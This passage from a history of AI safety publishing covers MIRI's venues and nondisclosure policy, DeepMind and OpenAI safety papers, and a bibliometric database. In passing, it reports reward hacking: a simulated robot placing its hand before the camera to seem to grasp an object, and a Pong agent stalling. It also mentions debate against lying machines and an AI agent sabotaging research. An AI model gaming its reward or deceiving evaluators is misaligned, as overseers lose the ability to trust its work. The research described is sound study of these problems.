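| 2016 | "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" | Garrabrant and others | AGI-16 (Artificial General Intelligence) |
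| 2017 | "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience" | Garrabrant and others | TARK |
| 2018 | "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" | Armstrong | NeurIPS |
| 2019 | "A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem" | Critch | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* |
| 2020 | "Cheating Death in Damascus" | Soares | *Journal of Philosophy* |
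| 2020 | "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" | Kosoy, Appel | *Journal of Applied Logics* |
| 2020 | "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" | Armstrong | IJCAI |

Three of the eight papers appeared at conferences that Russell named as CHAI's targets. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote two of them, one with three DeepMind researchers. MIRI's own staff therefore published very rarely at the big AI conferences. They had more success with logicians and philosophers, who were used to judging arguments and proofs about ideal reasoning.

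"Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, is the clearest example. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already chosen where to wait, based on a very reliable prediction of where he will be. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would cause the best results, gives him no stable advice, because as soon as he settles on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there. Soares and Levinstein argued for functional decision theory, in which the man asks what his way of deciding should recommend, given that Death's prediction depends on it too. Since he will meet Death in either city, the theory recommends staying in Damascus to avoid the journey. The preprint appeared in 2017 and the journal version in 2020.

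MIRI does not seem to have been in a hurry to announce journal publications. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) includes a "belated" announcement of Critch's paper, which had come out in 2019.

### Soares's complaint about AI venues

In *2018 Update*, Soares gave one reason he was uncomfortable with academic publishing. MIRI's main product was what he called deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. He couldn't make sense of it at ten, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about something. One problem was that such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He also apologised for his own academic papers,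 which he thought explained poorly what had originally confused him.

The accepted papers show that his complaint was too broad. TARK accepted the work on logical induction. Soares valued that work because it gave a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. TARK is on the edge of the AI field, but NeurIPS accepted CHAI's first assistance-game paper, which also replaced a vague problem with a precise one.

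"Embedded Agency" would have been much harder to publish at a conference like NeurIPS, because a reviewer looking for a theorem or an experiment would have had little to assess. Demski and Garrabrant describe why it is hard for an agent to reason about a world that contains it. For instance, the world is larger than the agent, and so is the set of logical consequences of its beliefs, so any beliefs it can compute must leave something out. The paper's value lies mostly in presenting several such difficulties as parts of one problem.

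Eight years later, others were trying to create the kind of venue Soares wanted. In early 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal in *An Alignment Journal*. It was for foundational work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. On 7 April, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published tentative plans under the same title. The Alignment Journal would pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper, with more for thorough and prompt reviews. Reviewers would stay anonymous during review, but the journal would name them by default if it accepted the paper. One reviewer would also write a "reviewer abstract" on the paper's strengths and weaknesses and on who should read it.

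After the summer of 2026, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors include Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the original assistance-game paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. The journal does not always require strict novelty, and it will consider a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong". It also seeks negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the reason for failure is clear. But it will reject research agendas without review if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Logical induction fits this scope easily, but "Embedded Agency", which restates MIRI's agenda, looks borderline.

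One of the new journal's organisers was also wary of speculative philosophical work. When a reader asked about it, the organiser replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. People from several parts of the field thought Soares had identified a real gap, but a journal may not be able to fill it entirely.

### The nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular expected safety benefit. The policy covered a programme begun in 2017 that looked for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to systems trained by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments used in most machine learning). MIRI hoped that systems built on these foundations would be easier to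 understand and align.

Soares's first reason was speed. He thought MIRI's researchers would find the important ideas sooner if they spent less time writing up their ideas and defending them to a wide audience. Speed mattered because MIRI considered advanced AI a likely cause of catastrophe and did not know how much time it had.

The second reason was that the ideas might help other people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but machine learning grew out of it. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed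 up AI in general. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea was.

This uncertainty led to the third reason, which was that researchers who expect to publish have to consider whether each idea is hazardous before they pursue it. Soares and others at MIRI had noticed that they were avoiding a wide range of ideas they had not yet checked for hazards. Under the new policy they could think first, talk to colleagues, and consider the hazards only when somebody wanted to release a result. MIRI had tried this at closed retreats, and participants reported thinking more freely. This is weak evidence, since people often feel productive at retreats. MIRI wrote two years later that the energy of small research retreats presumably came largely from their novelty and short length.

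Finally, Soares thought outsiders would lose little. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them. He compared MIRI's current work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his many discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn those notes into a few equations.

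These reasons partly conflict. If nobody outside MIRI could use its ideas, publishing them would hardly speed up AI. Soares answered that an idea that is useless now might matter in five or ten years. That is reasonable, but it assumes that powerful AI is still some way off, and he accepted that publishing was less dangerous if powerful AI was close. The argument from haste is strongest in that case. Someone unsure about the date, as MIRI's staff were, can give some weight to both arguments, but not full weight to both.

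### The costs

Soares listed the policy's drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because fewer people could try working with it. It would receive less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and could do less to speed up their work. Donors would find it harder to know whether MIRI deserved support. Keeping secrets would also be a practical and social burden. MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment, partly through workshops, but expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full. It had not adopted the policy earlier because it had needed money and outreach more.

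MIRI's fundraising totals do not show the damage the policy was expected to cause. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, when the policy was in force for at most part of the year. According to *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it had received about $6.4 million for the year by December 2020, without holding its usual winter fundraiser. But more of the money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which provided about a quarter of the 2018 total and roughly two thirds of the 2020 total. A large funder can ask to discuss private research, whereas most small donors have to rely on what they can read.

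Readers on LessWrong raised other objections in the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a link to the announcement posted by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. Ben Pace called the policy a very bad strategy for building a field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who would make the breakthroughs might still be students, who prepared for such work by reading what MIRI published and would find even rough notes useful. Alexander Turner, who was planning a dissertation on related subjects, did not want to spend it rediscovering things that MIRI already knew, but he still thought the policy might be beneficial.

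John Maxwell's comment is an example of the feedback that MIRI stood to lose. He noticed that MIRI used "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a function and changing the world to suit one's preferences. He doubted that the two had much in common, and thought MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. He could make this criticism only because MIRI had described its thinking in public. The commenters were mostly friendly to MIRI's aims, so their objections are probably milder than machine learning researchers' would have been.

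### What came of the unpublished work

The public share of MIRI's research shrank faster than its staff expected. Early in 2018, Garrabrant predicted how much progress that year's published work would represent in five areas. The work met his prediction in two areas and fell short in three, and MIRI noted that more of the research had stayed private than he had assumed. By 2020, most of MIRI's other research was also nondisclosed by default, and MIRI warned that what it published was unrepresentative of the whole. However, the work it found most interesting that year was public: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

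In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, compared with $3.75 million in 2018, though much of the 2020 spending went on other work and on moving staff during the pandemic.

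This doesn't prove that secrecy caused the failure, because ambitious research often fails in public too. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but they might equally have misunderstood the project, as Soares expected. Secrecy more clearly hurt other researchers. They can learn from a published failure which approaches to avoid and why, but they could learn very little from MIRI's brief account of a programme whose technical details it had never released.

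### New readers after 2023

MIRI later turned to a new audience of politicians and the public. In its 2024 strategy update, it presented this as the latest of several changes of direction since 2003. It now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. Policy and public communication were therefore likely to take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it set up communications and technical governance teams to work towards this.

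Its best-known publication since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. The governance team writes for officials and policy researchers, and in November 2025 it published a draft international agreement that would restrict the training of the most powerful AI systems. In 2018 Soares had wanted to leave persuasion to others until MIRI understood the problem better, but by 2025 he no longer expected anyone to solve it in time, so he was trying to persuade the public and governments.

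## What the DeepMind and OpenAI safety teams published

The safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI wrote mainly for machine learning researchers, as CHAI did. They usually put a paper on arXiv and described it in a post on their company's website at about the same time. Some papers later appeared at conferences, but several of the best known never did.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set much of both teams' agenda, though neither team wrote it. It described five ways in which a badly designed AI system could cause an accident. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, a Google research group then separate from DeepMind, and the others worked at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. This section includes the paper because two of the six, Amodei and Christiano, made up OpenAI's safety team a year later.

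The paper illustrates five problems with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (negative side effects), or disable its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, but it can't ask a person about every object (scalable oversight). It needs to try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

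Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work on these problems, suggested experiments but presented none of their own, and looked for flaws in the obvious solutions. For example, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

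*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was meant to let machine learning researchers take up its problems without first accepting an argument about superintelligence. It said that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to speculation that lacked precision. It described MIRI's research as more philosophical and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. CHAI's members, by contrast, wanted to tell the same readers openly that they were worried about advanced AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) described the 2016 list of problems as commonly cited, but compared three of them with real cases to find what such frameworks leave out.

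### Ten papers and where they appeared

Several later papers took up problems from the list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's judgements of short video clips. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small artificial worlds for testing whether an agent behaves safely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed ways to supervise machines on tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal.

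The table adds four papers that help test the claim that these teams issued preprints. Two apply the video-clip method to language models. A third adds human demonstrations to the method, and the fourth introduces Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robots for testing safe exploration. The table omits other papers, including DeepMind's "Safely Interruptible Agents", which appeared at UAI in 2016.

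| Paper | Team | Kind | First release | Company blog post | Conference or journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Google Brain, OpenAI and universities | Agenda | June 2016 | Google and OpenAI, June 2016 | None |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind | Experiment | June 2017 | DeepMind, 12 June 2017; OpenAI, 13 June 2017 | NeurIPS 2017 |
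| AI Safety Gridworlds | DeepMind | Test environments | November 2017 | DeepMind, November 2017 | None |
| AI safety via debate | OpenAI | Agenda, with a theorem and a small experiment | May 2018 | OpenAI, May 2018 | None |
| Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari | DeepMind and OpenAI | Experiment | November 2018 | None known | NeurIPS 2018 |
| Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling | DeepMind | Agenda | November 2018 | DeepMind, November 2018 | None |
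| AI Safety Needs Social Scientists | OpenAI | Agenda | February 2019 | OpenAI, February 2019 | *Distill*, 2019 |
| Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences | OpenAI | Experiment | September 2019 | OpenAI, September 2019 | None |
| Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning (Safety Gym) | OpenAI | Test environments | November 2019 | OpenAI, November 2019 | None |
| Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback | OpenAI | Experiment | September 2020 | OpenAI, September 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 |

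Four of the ten papers passed peer review, and the other six were issued only as preprints. Three of the four experimental papers appeared at NeurIPS. None of the four agendas appeared at a conference, but one passed peer review at the journal *Distill*. Chris Olah, one of *Distill*'s editors, had co-written *Concrete Problems* and was by then at OpenAI, though he may not have handled the article.

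Exceptions to this pattern include the 2019 experiment on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and both sets of test environments. Reviewers could have assessed all three, but none was reviewed. It is unclear whether the teams submitted them and were rejected or never submitted them.

### Learning from comparisons of video clips

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so someone first has to write down what earns a reward. It isn't clear how to write this down for a task such as scrambling an egg, although people can easily tell whether a robot is doing it well. Christiano and colleagues used such judgements instead of a written reward.

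The agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that better fits the task. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip. The agent trains with a standard learning algorithm, using these scores as its reward. All this happens at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour and the reward model keeps adjusting to their choices.

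The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the two clips have equal scores, this probability is one half. It rises to about 73 percent if the first clip scores one point more and about 95 percent if it scores three points more. This is the Boltzmann model from CHAI's papers, applied to clips, and chess players' Elo ratings work in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

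Most of the human judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. A typical comparison took them three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On eight tasks with simulated robots, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human feedback outscored those trained with the standard algorithm because people gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. In Qbert, the agent never cleared the first level.

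The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. The researchers themselves judged the clips for these new behaviours, so the result does not show that an untrained person could have taught the backflip.

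Some of the failures are more interesting for safety than the successes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. In another case from OpenAI's post, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth. More generally, an agent that learns from human approval may learn to look successful without succeeding.

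This was an easy paper for a conference to assess. The tasks had true scores, which the researchers hid from the agent but could use afterwards to measure its success. Other researchers had already worked on the same tasks, so reviewers could compare the results with standard ones. Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that one part, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed, made performance worse on some tasks. The human-feedback results came from single runs, while the others averaged three or five, but reviewers could see this weakness and take it into account.

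Readers could find the method useful without worrying about advanced AI. The introduction mentions misaligned objectives and cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*, but most of the paper is about how to learn more from less human time. The paper also presents the method as a special case of CHAI's assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. Christiano and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS about six months after posting it on arXiv.

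### Why research agendas rarely suited a conference

A reviewer has much less to check in a research agenda, such as MIRI's "Embedded Agency" or the one by Leike and colleagues, who proposed to build on the reward model and apply it to far harder tasks. They assumed that a machine can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Where a person could not evaluate the result alone, agents trained earlier would help. For instance, one agent might check the facts in a long report by another agent, while the person judged whether it was well written.

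DeepMind's 2018 paper "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" warned that success was not guaranteed and that nobody should treat its proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. It set out the questions that would show whether reward modeling could work.

Irving and colleagues proposed training two machines to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. One machine, Alice, gives a total and says how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the other machine, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who could never have counted all the primes, can find out whether Alice lied by checking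 whether that number is prime.

"AI Safety via Debate" includes a theorem that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof. The paper also reports an experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a third program, saw only the six pixels they revealed. It named the right digit 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent without a debate.

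But the theorem follows in a few lines from a textbook result, and the judge in the experiment was not a person. The idea depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left for future work to test on people. Irving and Askell's *Distill* article was partly meant to get those tests started. They suggested that people could play the debaters as well as the judge, so the tests could begin long before machines could hold such a conversation. The experiments would need psychologists and other social scientists, few of whom read NeurIPS papers, and OpenAI said it wanted to hire some.

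The theory of debate later reached a conference when ICML accepted *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) in 2024. The paper pointed out that an honest debater in the original scheme might need an exponential number of steps, which would be unworkable in practice. It gave new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. The first version's lack of peer review does not seem to have kept researchers from using the idea. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, based an argument that an AI research agent would not sabotage its company's work on debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still cites the 2018 paper as a preprint.

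The environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* are small grids, each with two scores. The agent sees its reward but not the second score, a performance function that measures what the designer wanted. In one environment, the quickest route to the goal involves pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. DeepMind released the code, so other researchers could run their own agents without waiting for a published version of the paper. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed the gridworlds and Safety Gym among the field's popular benchmarks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a newer use, in which researchers gave language models a text version of the grids and the available actions, but no description of the goal, the reward or what counted as safe.

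### What the companies could provide

The companies' advantage in computing power mattered less at first than it did later. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that the human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A project needs many such runs, but CHAI could have paid for them. By 2020, OpenAI was using human comparisons to train language models with billions of parameters to write summaries. Few university groups could have done this, and MIRI had no reason to try because it was not working on such systems.

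Having colleagues who built AI systems was probably a bigger advantage. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a learning algorithm that John Schulman of OpenAI had helped invent, and for the Atari games they used one based on DeepMind's work. They also thanked colleagues at both companies for reading drafts. The safety research later influenced the companies' AI systems in turn, when OpenAI used human comparisons and a reward model to train ChatGPT in 2022. A safety researcher at OpenAI could work directly with some of the engineers CHAI had to reach through its papers.

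The companies could also reach readers through their blogs. Both posts about the 2017 paper showed a video of the backflip and explained the method with little mathematics. In DeepMind's post, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) admitted more bluntly than the paper did that the method had failed in Qbert and Breakout. OpenAI ended its post by inviting readers to join its safety team. On the same day, The Register covered the paper for readers of technology news in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). One article is little evidence of how many people read the paper or applied for a job, but CHAI and MIRI probably had less chance of getting a news story about an ordinary technical paper.

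### Who decides what is released

A company's safety researchers need their employer's permission to publish. The company may withhold results that would embarrass it or help a competitor, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The DeepMind and OpenAI teams' publications are therefore less reliable evidence of what they found than CHAI's are. MIRI also withheld research, but it had no product to protect, and it announced and explained its policy.

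OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". MIRI gave a similar reason for withholding its work. But OpenAI also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, which suggested that its safety team would publish more openly than the rest of the company.

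OpenAI soon acted on the first part. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages over the following months. It still published a paper on how the model worked. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called this fear "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to release later systems step by step.

DeepMind said in 2017 that safety research needed to be open and collaborative so that good practices would spread. The companies also had a commercial reason to allow publication, because a paper on supervising an agent usually gives competitors little help in building a better product. The early papers support DeepMind's explanation to some extent, since both companies reported agents that cheated or failed. But these agents were playing old video games, and admitting their faults did the companies no harm.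 Publishing a similar result about a product with millions of users would be a much harder test of their openness.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The report cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers could not be published at all. These accounts all rely on the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another.

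Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claim that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This is the most troubling claim for safety research, because finding weaknesses in models is a large part of what a safety team does. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. The published accounts don't show how many safety papers the policies affected, if any.

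### Company safety research in 2025 and 2026

The companies still use preprints and conferences, but they now publish much of their safety work in other forms. The most prominent is the system card, a technical report that a company releases with a new model to describe the model's capabilities, risks and testing. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023 and has continued to do so for its major models. Outside experts may take part in the testing, but no independent reviewers decide whether the report is good enough to publish. System cards probably reach more journalists and officials than conference papers do.

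The company also decides whether the tests are good enough for the model to go on sale. OpenAI (2025) described an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee that can delay a major release until the committee is satisfied. This lets people at OpenAI act on bad results, but it does not replace peer review, because everyone who makes these decisions belongs to the company or its board.

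Both companies also publish shorter pieces for specialists. DeepMind's safety researchers have had their own blog since 2018 and post on the Alignment Forum, and OpenAI opened a separate blog for alignment research in late 2025. Teams can use these outlets to release work that a conference might not accept, such as negative results. In March 2025, days before the Financial Times report, DeepMind researchers wrote on the Alignment Forum that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, had done badly on practical tasks and that the team would give work on them lower priority.

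The split between agendas and experiments has also lasted. DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a long agenda, came out in April 2025 as a preprint with a post on the company's website. OpenAI's "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a set of experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, came out as a preprint in 2023 and appeared at ICML in 2024.

OpenAI's public commitments on publishing have become less specific. In April 2026 Altman set out five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them mentions publishing research or repeats the 2018 Charter's statement about sharing safety work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more personal and more political than the Charter. Altman did promise to explain when and why OpenAI's principles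 change, and accepted that the company deserves a lot of scrutiny.

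## Counts of papers and citations

The four groups' own publication lists follow different rules, but Riedel and Deibel (2020) applied the same rules to all four and to 13 other organisations in their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They wanted to help donors judge safety organisations by their research, and to give later researchers a bibliography to build on.

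### What the database includes

The database holds about 930 items, but the analysis uses only about 360. These are works from 2016 to 2020, in formats meant for formal review, linked to at least one of the 17 organisations. Riedel and Deibel tried to find every such work. They asked the organisations for lists, and nearly all replied. They also searched the references of review articles. Their collection of blog posts, older papers and papers from outside the 17 organisations is much less complete.

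Riedel and Deibel counted a work only if it dealt in substance with the safety of transformative AI and was written because of that concern. They left out any paper that would probably exist even if nobody worried about the subject. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers avoid the term for the sake of appearances. It had to be written for other researchers, which would exclude a popular book such as Russell's *Human Compatible*, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* qualified because it contains a good deal of research. The quality threshold was low, and anything fit for arXiv met it.

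The test of motivation probably excluded much of CHAI's output, because many of the 183 entries on CHAI's own list are about subjects such as auctions and computer networks.

Riedel and Deibel also sorted the works by subject and by type. "Technical safety" covers the design and understanding of AI systems, while "meta safety" covers forecasting, governance and policy. The table lists the main types, with an example that fits each definition.

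| Type | Definition | Example | In the main count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | In the peer-reviewed proceedings of a conference | "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CHAI) | Yes |
| Journal article | In a peer-reviewed journal | "Cheating Death in Damascus" (MIRI) | Yes |
| Manuscript | On a preprint server or meant for academic publication, but without peer review | "AI safety via debate" (OpenAI) | Yes |
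| White paper | Issued by an institution without outside peer review | A MIRI technical report | Yes |
| Web content | Blog posts, forum posts, wikis and press releases | Garrabrant's posts on Cartesian frames (MIRI) | No |

The counts also include books, book chapters and theses, and a preprint adds as much to a group's total as a NeurIPS paper does. Counting preprints equally helps the companies, since six of the ten prominent safety papers with authors at OpenAI or DeepMind never passed peer review.

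### Dividing the credit for joint papers

Researchers at different organisations often write papers together, so counting each paper once for every organisation involved would inflate the totals. Riedel and Deibel used fractional credit instead.

Suppose CHAI and DeepMind write a paper together that receives 120 citations, and CHAI writes another alone that receives 30. CHAI gets credit for half of the joint paper and all of its own, which makes 1.5 papers and 60 + 30 = 90 citations. DeepMind gets 0.5 papers and 60 citations. These add up to two papers and 150 citations, the correct totals. If each organisation got full credit for the joint paper, the totals would be three papers and 270 citations.

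Splitting credit equally among organisations ignores who did the work, as Riedel and Deibel acknowledge. An organisation is associated with a paper if an author lists it as an affiliation or thanks it for funding. The Future of Life Institute, which funded Russell before CHAI opened, is one of the 17 organisations. If a CHAI author acknowledges a grant from it, CHAI gets only half the credit for the paper.

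Universities and companies outside the 17 listed organisations do not seem to receive any share of the credit for a paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, only one of whom worked at OpenAI. The others' institutions are not on the list (CHAI had not yet opened). If no other listed organisation had a link to the paper, OpenAI would receive credit for all of it, including every citation. Because the paper is so well known, this could noticeably change OpenAI's total.

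Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but not MIRI, as the largest contributors of technical work. The organisations' citation totals were so unequal that Riedel and Deibel had to enlarge part of their chart to make the smaller totals visible. They called the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "massive". A citation count measures at best how much researchers discussed a paper, and they compared relying on it to judging a subject's importance by how much people talk about it on Twitter.

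### The drop in 2020

Whether the field appears to be growing or shrinking can depend on what is counted. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell by about a third between 2019 and 2020, but a broader count of technical work rose.

| Technical work included | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
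| Formal papers and web posts from all organisations | 125 | 161 | +29% |

By subtraction, papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, and web posts rose from 33 to 79. Some research may therefore have moved to other institutions and to forums. But a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and Riedel and Deibel described their selection of posts as very haphazard, so the apparent growth in posts may partly reflect which ones they happened to find.

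They could not explain the drop in formal papers. Most of it was in conference papers, but the pandemic may not be the reason, because conference papers on governance and other "meta" subjects increased. Their dating rule should, if anything, have raised the count for 2020. They dated a preprint by its first appearance and changed the date if a journal or conference later published it, so the latest year gained both new preprints and older ones that had just been published.

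Delay is another possible cause, because researchers take time to report new papers to their organisations and review articles cannot cite work that appeared after them. Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large, but saw no reason why it should affect only technical papers. The reason may be NeurIPS, which publishes many technical papers and few on governance. It met in December 2020, and Riedel and Deibel released the database on the 22nd of that month.

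A later count somewhat supports this explanation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post from 2026, describes a tracker of safety papers from all authors at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The tracker lists 9 papers in 2019 and 26 in 2020. These numbers are small and the tracker defines safety differently, but safety research at the main conferences apparently did not shrink in 2020.

### MIRI without its web posts

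A count that leaves out web content misses most of what MIRI published. Almost none of the pieces in MIRI's review of 2018 would count, and the posts on embedded agency would count only as the one preprint that came out of them. The count misses much less from CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, because they wrote up most of their main work as papers.

The figures for 2020 are particularly misleading about MIRI. According to Riedel and Deibel, apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 works in the database were papers, such as "Cheating Death in Damascus", that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. The count omits MIRI's new work on Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, and no database could include the results that MIRI kept internal under its 2018 policy.

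According to Riedel, the database already held 358 web items, including 106 from the Alignment Forum and 38 from LessWrong. Adding such posts to the counts would not be simple, because Google Scholar does not collect citations for them. Riedel suggested using comments and votes to find the most notable ones. But a vote takes less effort than a citation, and because it usually comes from someone already interested in alignment, it would not show whether MIRI had readers elsewhere.

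### Steinhardt's objection

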